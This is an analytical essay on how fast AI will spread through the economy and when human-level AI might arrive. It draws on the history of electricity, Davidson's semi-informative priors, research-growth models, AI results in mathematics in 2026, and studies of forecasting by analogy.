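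*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Innovation turns them into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation in slides with the same title. In early adoption, individuals use AI to make simple apps. In adaptation, people change how they do things to suit the technology. In the electric factory, early adoption was buying a motor to turn the old shaft, and adaptation was building a new plant.

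Each stage has its own obstacles, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the rest. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay published in September 2025, gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernise are now obvious. Better computers alone won't solve this, because the difficulty is getting institutions to act together.

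The guide clarifies the thesis more than it revises it. Many readers became more sympathetic to the original essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor tell these readers that they may have misunderstood it. The two expect AI to change society slowly even if its abilities keep improving rapidly, so neither a poor release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of the thesis. The high scores of GPT-6 Astra are therefore not evidence against it. They now describe the thesis as a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who already accepts that AI affects society through a long chain of causes.

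But a claim that is almost a tautology can't also show that the chain will take decades to complete. That requires evidence about how fast firms are changing. The guide makes one dated forecast, that the world of 2027 will be "pretty much like the world in 2025". It doesn't describe 2035 or 2045, partly because it treats the outcome as depending on political choices. This is a reasonable attitude to politics, but it leaves few predictions that anyone can check.

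### Software without new factories

A manufacturer who wanted unit drive needed a motor for every machine and often a new building. A company that already uses AI can often move to a better model by changing a setting, and the developer can release that model to all its customers on the same day. This seems different from electricity, where much of the delay came from buildings and machines that lasted for decades.

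AI may also help with its own adoption. Unlike a motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system can write the code that connects it to a firm's records and answer employees' questions about how to use it. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, describes an OpenAI agent called Dots that operates a computer and connected applications by itself. A firm with such an agent can keep its existing software.

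Dots, though, is in some ways like the motors that manufacturers attached to their old shafts. Those motors were easy to adopt because nothing else in the factory had to change, which is also why they brought only small gains. An agent that fills in a form faster saves some time, but the firm may gain more by working out that it no longer needs the form.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but objects to inferring from this that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound. A technology that will transform the economy in ten years and one that will need fifty can look much alike in their third year, so slow early effects are only weak evidence for the longer period.

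Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI are outside the AI system. They say this holds even for AI that improves its own design, because a better design does not remove a legal requirement or get a hospital to reorganise its wards. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what slows firms down. If they mainly lack technical skill, AI can supply it, but if the main obstacle is getting people to agree on new arrangements, more capable AI may not help much.

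### Adoption by late 2026

Consumers have taken up AI much faster than households took up electric light. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, cites Bloomberg's figures of more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 100 million paying customers. That is about one person in seven worldwide using it weekly, four years after ChatGPT's release. Electric light had reached 3% of American homes after 17 years. The comparison favors ChatGPT, because opening a free account is much easier than wiring a house, and only about one weekly user in twelve pays.

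Growth has also slowed. ChatGPT's weekly users more than tripled between October 2024 and October 2025, from 250 million to 800 million, and rose by half in the following year. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then on course to reach a billion weekly users seven months later than it had expected. But a slowdown at this size is hardly a sign of slow diffusion, since the ChatGPT app reached a billion *monthly* users in three years, whereas Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took between five and eight.

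User numbers do not measure how much people have changed what they do. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with individual accounts use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time, which suggests that some are moving beyond a first trial. However, OpenAI is describing its own product, and the data exclude business accounts.

The US Census Bureau provides the best regular measure of AI use by businesses. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). That is a rate of six percentage points a year. Electric motors went from 5% to 25% of factory power between 1899 and 1909, a gain of only about two points a year.

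AI is therefore spreading through firms about three times as fast as electric motors did at a similar level, but the two percentages measure different things. A firm counts as an AI user however little it uses AI, whereas a factory with one small motor and a large steam engine added almost nothing to the electric share of horsepower. Nobody has an equally good measure of how much of a firm's work AI does.

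*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern of rising use and flat results, which resembles that of American industry before 1919.

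Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, though. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, competition may force them to lower their prices, so the savings go to customers instead of adding to profit. The survey also counts firms that report any effect, so the share could stay at 37% while the effect within those firms grew.

Software development is a better test, because programmers were early users of AI and don't need a new factory to benefit from it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

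A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. If coding is a share *s* of the time needed for a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, then a release takes 1 − *s* + *s*/2.8 of the old time. For releases to rise by 30%, this fraction must equal 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which makes *s* about 36%. Under these assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to publish it.

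The calculation treats extra coding activity as extra speed, which is generous, since some of the additional code may be worthless. It also assumes that AI does nothing for the other 64% of the work, which will probably become less accurate as AI systems learn to plan and test software. Those skills would do less to fix the missing downloads, because downloads depend on whether anyone wants another program.

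So far, the critics of *AI as Normal Technology* are right about how quickly people start using AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the benefits come later. But the results for 2026 can't show how much later. They are also compatible with AI turning out to be less useful than its buyers hope. People who compare AI with electricity tend to overlook this possibility, because the benefits of electricity did eventually come.

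### Which dates electricity can help with

The history of electricity is most useful for forecasting when AI that is already on sale will raise national productivity. Forecasters could look for firms that have reorganised their work, since the number of motors was a poor guide to productivity before 1919. The history is much less useful for predicting a particular year, because the result depends on the starting date. Edison's first sales came 37 years before the productivity surge of 1919 to 1929 began. Counting 37 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2059, but counting from the expert systems sold in 1984 gives 2021.

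The first of these dates is two years after 2057, the year some versions of the genetics comparison give for human-level AI. The two dates do not support each other, because the first is for a productivity surge. ChatGPT's billion users are not evidence that human-level AI is close, either. Rapid diffusion can bring in money for research, but it does not measure how many ideas are still missing.

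Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit, but they don't base that doubt on the spread of electricity. In their guide, they compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

Predicting when human-level AI will change the economy therefore requires estimating both when it will be invented and how long its main economic effect will take to follow. If it is invented in 2040 and the delay is 15 years, the main effect comes around 2055. The history of electricity helps only with estimating the delay, and even there it may mislead, because human-level AI, unlike electricity, could presumably also plan a firm's reorganisation.

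By 1901, however, factory owners could have learned from Crocker how to get more out of an electric plant, and most waited about twenty years because their old plants still made money. Better advice on planning would not have changed that, but competition from newly built factories could have. New companies organised around AI from the start may put the same pressure on older firms.

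## From past intervals to probabilities

It took 101 years to get from Mendel to the genetic code. If human-level AI takes as long, counting from the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, it will arrive in 2057. To estimate the chance that it arrives by then, a forecaster also needs an assumption about how much the waits for such discoveries vary.

### What a single wait can show

The simplest assumption is that success is equally likely in every year, however long people have already been trying. Statisticians call such waits exponential. If they average m years, the chance that a wait ends within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m), where e is about 2.718. With an average of 100 years, one wait in twenty ends within about five years, and another one in twenty lasts more than 300.

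Suppose a forecaster knows only that one wait lasted 100 years and wants to estimate the average wait. She can rule out any average that would put 100 years among the shortest 5% or the longest 5% of waits.

1. If the average is short, 100 years is a surprisingly long wait. The chance of waiting at least that long is e^(−100/m), which equals 5% when 100/m is about 3.0. The average is then about 33 years.
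2. If the average is long, 100 years is a surprisingly short wait. The chance of waiting no longer than that is 1 − e^(−100/m), which equals 5% when 100/m is about 0.0513. The average is then about 1,950 years.

Her 90% range for the average therefore runs from about 33 to 1,950 years.

The range for the next wait is wider still, even if AI and genetics have the same average wait. For two such waits, the chance that the second is at most r times as long as the first is r/(1 + r). This is 5% for r = 1/19 and 95% for r = 19, so after a first wait of 100 years, the 90% range for the second is about 5 to 1,900 years. Counted from 1956, that range runs from about 1961 to 3856.

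Genetics advanced through several discoveries rather than a single stroke of luck, so it may be better to treat the century as four equally hard stages, such as rediscovering Mendel's laws, placing genes on chromosomes, identifying DNA and reading the code. Lucky and unlucky stages then tend to cancel out, and the 90% range for the average narrows to about 52 to 293 years. But using this range for AI requires assuming that AI also needs four such stages, which nobody knows.

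More cases would narrow the range. Eleven exponentially distributed waits averaging 100 years would give a range of about 65 to 178 years, provided they were chosen without regard to how they turned out.

### A median for "five to 500 years"

By 1977, McCarthy was giving reporters a range of five to 500 years, without probabilities. One way to add them is to treat the range as log-uniform, so that each doubling of the wait has the same probability. A wait of 5 to 10 years is then as likely as one of 200 to 400. The median wait is the square root of 5 × 500, or 50 years, which gives 2027. This interpretation is not McCarthy's, and other assumptions give different dates. The median is about 2229 if every year in the range is equally likely, and 2054 if the log-uniform range starts in 2004, when he repeated it.

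The median also moves later than 2027 if human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2026. Waits of up to 49 years are then ruled out, and the new median wait is the square root of 49 × 500, or about 157 years from 1977, which gives 2134. The forecast moves by more than a century, and the only new information about AI is that it has not arrived yet. Early success is still possible despite the late median, with a chance of about 8% in the following ten years.

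### Counting failed years

Tom Davidson developed a more careful method for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learns once a year how much research people have done and whether they have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should assign to AGI being built by 2036.

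He treats each year as a trial that may succeed or fail. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains this approach with diagrams. The traditional way to estimate the chance of success in such trials is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at 1/(n + 2). Applied to the 64 years up to 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

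Davidson rejects this because the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Nobody should have believed that in 1956, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The result also depends on the unit of time. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years becomes 99%.

He therefore replaces the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, p, for the chance that the first year succeeds. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(1/p + n). With p = 1/100 and the 70 years from 1956 to 2026, that is 1/170, so the chance of another failure is 169/170. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the one after is 170/171, and so on. Over ten years this gives

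169/170 × 170/171 × … × 178/179 = 169/179,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of ten more failures is about 94%, which leaves about 6% for success. In general, the chance of success within k years after n failures is

k / (1/p + n + k − 1).

With n = 70, it produces these results:

| First-trial probability | Success within 10 years | Success by 2057 | Further wait for an even chance |
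|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 30% | 71 years |
| 1/100 | 6% | 16% | 169 years |
| 1/170 | 4% | 11% | 239 years |
| 1/300 | 3% | 8% | 369 years |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 3% | 1,069 years |

The same formula can be applied to the genetics comparison. If 101 years is the median wait, p is 1/102, because the formula gives an even chance of success within 1/p − 1 years. The chance of human-level AI by 2057 is then 15%, and it does not reach 50% until 2197. Davidson's framework treats the 101 years as the median of a very wide distribution, not as a fixed interval to add to 1956, and it treats the 70 years that have already passed without success as a reason to think the problem is harder than average.

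Past failures are a strong reason to lower the forecast only if the forecaster expected quick success. With p = 1/2, seventy failures reduce the chance for the next year from 1/2 to 1/72. With p = 1/300, they reduce it only from 1/300 to 1/370. This supports McCarthy's reply to Lighthill that 25 years without success did not prove failure, since someone who began at 1/300 would have lowered the yearly chance by less than 8% over those years. A critic who thinks AGI is very unlikely therefore needs another argument, such as Lighthill's about the combinatorial explosion. Davidson concludes that any forecast below about 5% for AGI by 2036 must come mainly from a belief that AGI was always going to be extremely hard.

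The starting year matters less than it did when people transferred intervals directly. With p = 1/300, Davidson's chance for 2036 is 4.2% if the count starts in 1956 and 4.8% if it starts in 2000. He also considers starting in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to reduce their work. Counting every ancient year as a full trial makes the chance tiny, but technology advanced very slowly then, so he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The ancient years then amount to only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the chance is still about 3%.

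### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Almost everything in the table depends on p, and Davidson estimates it from four reference classes.

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field was explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median gives p = 1/76. But the list leaves out failures, and Davidson's conservative estimate for this class, 1/300, tries to allow for this selection effect. It corresponds to a median of 299 years, about four times as long. Davidson had no list of failures to count, so he had to judge the size of the correction himself.

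Another class consists of inventions that transformed work and society. These are so rare that AGI in particular can hardly have had a yearly chance above 1/130. He also checks what his method implies for other technologies. He supposes that researchers in 2020 were trying to build about ten transformative technologies, so a p much above 1/100 for each would imply an implausible number of revolutions per decade.

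The fourth class is mathematical conjectures, for which he uses data from AI Impacts. That group studied how long notable conjectures stay open, without deliberately choosing hard ones, and found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. At that rate, about 45% of conjectures are solved within a century and half within about 118 years.

Such a rate has an advantage over the interval from Mendel to the genetic code, because it can take unsolved conjectures into account. But it may have its own selection effect, since a conjecture proved within a month has little time to become notable. Davidson considers these data the best of the four classes but also the least relevant, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Joe Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, thought they were more relevant than that because they help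 show how often breakthroughs of any kind happen.

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for p, with a central value of 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

His final estimate is higher, at 8%, because he also repeats the calculation with research effort and computing power in place of years and averages the results. He gives 10% of the initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The estimate is 1% with cautious choices throughout and 18% with bold ones. For 2100, the central estimate is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. If the person in isolation also learns that AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%.

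### What the method leaves out

Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do, and by late 2026 there is a lot of it. Anyone using his result has to add that evidence afterwards. The table gives a 6% chance for the next ten years, or odds of 10 to 169. Suppose a forecaster thinks that systems as capable as those of 2026 are five times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives within ten years as in one where it doesn't. She multiplies the odds by five, which raises the chance to 23%. If she thinks they are twenty times as likely, it rises to 54%. She gets her starting point from the history of other sciences, but her view of present systems soon matters more, and she can't use that history to decide whether the right factor is five or twenty.

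Two reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, objected to a draft that gave the result as 7.3%. They thought the inputs were far too vague to justify a decimal place, and perhaps too vague for any single number. This seems right, and Davidson considers anything beyond one significant figure meaningless.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more damaging criticism. In Davidson's basic model, the yearly chance of success is highest at the beginning and then declines. If the true chance is instead concentrated around some later period, the model will be most wrong about the chance of early arrival, which is what the report is meant to estimate. In genetics, for example, biologists had practically no chance of reading the code before they learned the structure of DNA in 1953, and then they needed only 13 years.

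Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. When he gave them the same chance of success within the first century as the basic model, they produced lower probabilities at first and higher ones later. After about fifty years, the two kinds of model agreed to within a factor of two, because the step-by-step models leave open how many steps remain. This is a fair answer to Hanson for someone who knows nothing about AI except its age. But a biologist in 1954 knew that a major step had just been taken, and she should have included that in her estimate.

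Halpern called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He objected that combining many rough estimates into one probability hides how unsure the forecaster is. Davidson replied with an example of how combining estimates can affect a decision. Suppose there are five equally credible estimates, four of which imply that AGI is far off and one that it is near. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far off, and not preparing is worth 1 either way. Preparing is worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value does not prepare. But preparing needlessly loses 1, while failing to prepare when AGI is near loses 2, so someone who wants to limit her worst regret prepares, given the same five estimates.

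### Counting research instead of years

Growth in the number of researchers can shorten a wait considerably. Suppose a problem needs as much work as today's researchers would do in 100 years, and that their effort grows continuously by 10% a year. After T years, they have done

(e^(0.1T) − 1) / 0.1

years' worth of work at today's pace. This reaches 100 when e^(0.1T) is 11, so T is ten times the natural logarithm of 11, or about 24 years. With growth of 4.3%, the average Davidson uses for American research from 1930 to 2014, it takes 39 years.

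Rapid growth also reduces the effect of misjudging the amount of work. If the problem really needs 200 years of work at today's pace, it will take about 30 years with 10% growth, instead of 24.

The same arithmetic applies to the century of genetics from 1865 to 1966. Nobody has measured how fast effort in the field grew over that period, but if it grew by 4.3% a year, the century contained only as much work as 23 years at the 1966 level.

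Work may also become less productive as a field uses up its easier ideas. Davidson takes account of this with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if past discoveries make researchers more productive and negative if they make new ideas harder to find. The number of researchers grew exponentially through the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, so Jones concluded that φ must be below 1.

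In this model, the level of technology doubles when the total research ever done reaches 2^(1−φ) times its current amount. If φ is 0, total research has to double, which takes about 7 years when effort grows by 10% a year. If φ is −1, it has to quadruple, which takes about 14 years at the same growth rate.

For this reason Davidson counts each 1% increase in total research as a trial, rather than each year of one person's work. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year gets the same result as before. He estimates from the number of published papers that AI research grows by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as roughly 2.6 ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 become 164 trials and the next 16 become 41. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 41/(300 + 164 + 40), or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years. Counting increases in computing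 power instead gives 15%, because computation was getting cheaper and companies were spending much more on it.

### A century in a decade

Davidson's calculation assumes human researchers, whose number can't grow very fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that if AI does the research, it could produce a century of technological progress in just a few years. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, estimates in a summary that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than twentyfold a year, and says a century's progress in a decade is likely even on conservative assumptions.

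Growth like that quickly makes a small contribution large. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people do, twentyfold yearly growth would raise its output to 2% of theirs after one year, 40% after two, and eight times theirs after three. A forum post introducing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the conclusion does not require AI to improve its own software in a loop, or computing power to keep growing. It does require that AI can "meaningfully" substitute for human researchers, and most of the disagreement is about that condition.

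The fact that ideas get harder to find is a weaker objection than it seems, because it slows progress over an ordinary century just as much as over a decade of faster research. A century of research growing at 4.3% a year multiplies the total research ever done by about 74. In Jones's model the level of technology depends only on that total, so a decade brings a century's progress if it also multiplies the total by 74. For any value of φ below 1, this requires research effort to roughly double every year for ten years. No human profession could grow that fast for a decade, but growing twentyfold a year would be far more than enough, as long as the additional labour is as useful as the old.

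Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Suppose researchers spend a tenth of their time waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would be only ten times as fast, just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. If they spent a quarter of their time waiting, research would be only four times as fast, and the same progress would take 25 years.

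More theories would hardly have sped up the work on the genetic code, for example. AI could presumably have saved some time by suggesting better experiments, but Nirenberg's laboratory would still have had to make and test the triplets.

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics doesn't have this bottleneck, because a proof needs no laboratory and other mathematicians can often check it quickly. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Fortune (2026) reports that the result came on a Sunday afternoon and had been verified by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning.

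The conjecture had been open for 87 years. At the rate AI Impacts found, about 40% of conjectures are solved within that time, so the length of the wait was not unusual. But the rate describes how fast people solve conjectures, and it will be out of date if AI now solves them much faster.

Within two weeks, on 1 August, OpenAI announced ten further advances by Astra, which it had not yet released. They included solutions to three of the many problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that such models were dramatically changing how people do mathematical research. Timothy Gowers, another leading mathematician, had a less pleasant experience. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, at its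 first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues, including Terence Tao, used AI on a large collection of problems and published the results in November 2025. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano estimates that an expert might have needed a few months for each problem, whereas his group got comparable results in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. If "a few months" means ninety days, that is about sixty times faster.

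The figure applies to the problems on which the method worked. Tao warned in the same article that models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Nobody can calculate a success rate without the number of attempts. Ten solved problems would be a rate of 10% if the model tried a hundred, but 0.1% if it tried ten thousand. Some of the successes were also less impressive than they appeared. Scientific American describes most of AI's help with Erdős's problems as an improved search of the existing literature, though in at least two cases a model had constructed an original proof with little human input.

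The results from mathematics therefore show that AI can replace some research labour, in the field where replacing it should be easiest. They are better evidence for MacAskill and Moorhouse's condition than anyone had when the paper appeared in March 2025. They are much weaker evidence about biology or engineering, where someone has to build and test things. AI research lies somewhere in between, because researchers can test many ideas in software but the largest experiments take a lot of computing power and time.

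Davidson's formula gives a rough idea of how much the forecast would change if research sped up. If trials are counted by increases in total research, with growth of 11% a year, the seventy years to 2026 contain 179 trials. If growth continues at that rate, the next ten years add 26, and with p = 1/300 the chance of AGI within the decade is 5%. If AI makes total research double every year instead, the decade adds about 161 trials, and the chance rises to 25%.

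The second figure is somewhat circular, however, because a system that could do *all* the work of researchers would already come close to meeting Davidson's definition of AGI. Only partial automation can bring the date of AGI forward, and most of the century of progress in a decade would come after AGI.

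## How forecasts by analogy have done when tested

Davidson's formula converts past waiting times into probabilities, but nobody will know for years whether those probabilities are accurate. Researchers have tested forecasting by analogy on questions that resolve sooner, such as how a strike will end, and have compared old technology forecasts with what happened. None of this work tests using the history of one field to predict the date of a discovery in another, which is the kind of forecast people want for AI.

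### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts how eight real conflicts would end. They disguised the conflicts and threw out the answers of anyone who recognised one. For each conflict, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes. Some simply picked the one they expected. For the others, the procedure had five steps:

1. The researchers wrote a short description of the conflict.
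2. They found experts likely to know of similar ones.
3. Each expert described as many similar conflicts as he or she could remember.
4. The expert listed similarities and differences, rated each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10, and said which of the possible outcomes its result most resembled.
5. The researchers took the result of the highest-rated conflict as the forecast.

One expert, for example, compared a hostile bid for a telephone company to a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the option in which the bidder succeeds at about the original price, so that option became the forecast.

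The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing at random | Experts' own judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players' pay demand | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
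| New way of selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries' dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Experts using their own judgement did little better than guessing. Structured analogies did better than the experts' own judgement in seven of the eight conflicts, but more than half of the forecasts made with them were still wrong. If the procedure made no difference, an advantage this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The journal version, Green and Armstrong (2007), gives the same averages.

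The experiment has weaknesses. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they grouped people who could think of no similar conflict with those who used their own judgement. This grouping seems harmless, since those people did slightly better than the rest of the group.

### Who benefited

Experts who thought of one similar conflict were right 38% of the time, only slightly more than the 34% for those who looked for similar conflicts and found none. Those who thought of two or more were right 56% of the time. Someone who argues from Mendel to AI usually has only one analogy.

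When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all of an expert's analogies, however, accuracy fell from 46% to about 40%, so having more analogies did not help by adding evidence. Perhaps people who could think of several conflicts understood that kind of conflict better, or had a better chance of finding a close match.

Forecasts were also more accurate when the expert knew the earlier conflict at first hand. They were right 49% of the time when the expert or someone close to them had lived through it, and 37% when they knew of it only from other people's accounts. Experts who had several analogies and direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, but they made only 23 forecasts. Nobody has direct experience of the century from Mendel to the genetic code, so AI forecasts that use it as an analogy can't benefit from such experience.

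Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less. Discussing the problem with others took about 15 minutes longer and did not improve the forecasts. In 22 cases, an expert's own prediction contradicted the analogies he or she had supplied. Of those predictions, 25% were right, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45% of the cases.

These were all forecasts of decisions, and none of the options concerned timing. The decision-makers had only a few courses of action, and someone in a similar position had usually faced the same choice before. A forecaster asked when a discovery will happen has no such short list. The experiment therefore supports some habits, such as looking for several cases and rating their similarity before drawing a conclusion, but it does not show that analogies can predict when a discovery will happen.

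### How long things take, and how much they sell

Analogies have had some success in predicting how long work will take, at least for ordinary projects. Green and Armstrong retell a story by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a small team in Israel on a new school curriculum. He asked each member how long they would need to prepare a proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of such work about similar projects. The colleague said that about 40% of those teams had given up, that none of the others had finished in under seven years, and that their own team was probably below average. The work took eight years.

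This is how the outside view is supposed to work. The colleague knew many cases of the same kind of work and remembered the failures. He had this information when he gave his first estimate, but did not use it until Kahneman asked about it. This is only one anecdote, though, and people retell it because the outside view proved more accurate.

An experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) supports the same conclusion. They asked 123 people when they would finish a computer assignment, and most were too optimistic. Those who first recalled similar assignments were twice as likely as the others to finish by the date they had predicted.

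A company launching a product has no past sales to extrapolate, so it could use the sales of an earlier product instead. Green and Armstrong found only one test of analogies for forecasting sales, and it covered promotions rather than launches. In that test, McIntyre, Achabal and Miller (1993) used a structured form of analogy to forecast sales of two products during a promotion, and did no better than an experienced buyer. Two products are too few to support a general conclusion. Green and Armstrong had searched several databases and written to two mailing lists with 857 members in total, so there was evidently little other evidence to find by 2004.

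### Old technology forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list after the century ended, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, far too few for innovations described as "very likely". Forecasts about computers and communication did better, with about 80% correct.

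Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but they could not explain why from their data.

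Co-author Carie Mullins had written a report on the same question for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), she found that forecasters who extrapolated measured trends predicted timing better than those who relied on opinion. She also warned against forecasts with no date, measure or event that anyone can check. Because Mullins worked on both studies, their agreement that method and time range matter is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent studies.

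She compared trends with opinions, so her comparison does not test analogy separately. A historical analogy resembles an opinion in that somebody has to judge which past case is similar. It also lacks a trend's main advantage. Someone extrapolating computer speeds has dozens of measurements and will notice within a few years if the trend breaks, whereas the history of genetics provides only one interval. The good record of computer forecasts offers little reassurance, since Simon's chess forecast was also about computers and was thirty years off.

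### Ninety-five dates for AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. This Armstrong is Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, not the Armstrong who worked with Green.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. Under this rule, McCarthy's "five to 500 years" from 1977 would count as a forecast of 2229, which leaves out how uncertain McCarthy was.

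Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could not mark any forecast correct. They could count 15 as failures because their dates had passed, and check how well the rest agreed. The dates were often fifty years apart, so many must be wrong. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that the forecasts could still be informative as a group, since a wide spread of dates may fairly reflect how uncertain the answer is.

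Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support. Of 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

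Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the pair misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. As a result, Brooks, Good, Kurzweil and two others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

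Armstrong then sorted the forecasters properly and found clear differences. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. These differences don't show which group is right. People who expect success soon are more likely to choose that line of work, so the first group's optimism may have led to their expertise rather than come from it.

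Armstrong and Sotala also thought it damning that the failed predictions looked like the others, with many set 15 to 25 years ahead. But only forecasts whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, so the failures were bound to be mostly short forecasts. A 1970 forecast that AI would take a century, for example, could not yet have failed.

The collection also contains only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, according to Muehlhauser, and all three compared trends in computing power with estimates of the brain's. It therefore provides little evidence of how opinion changed after the early disappointments.

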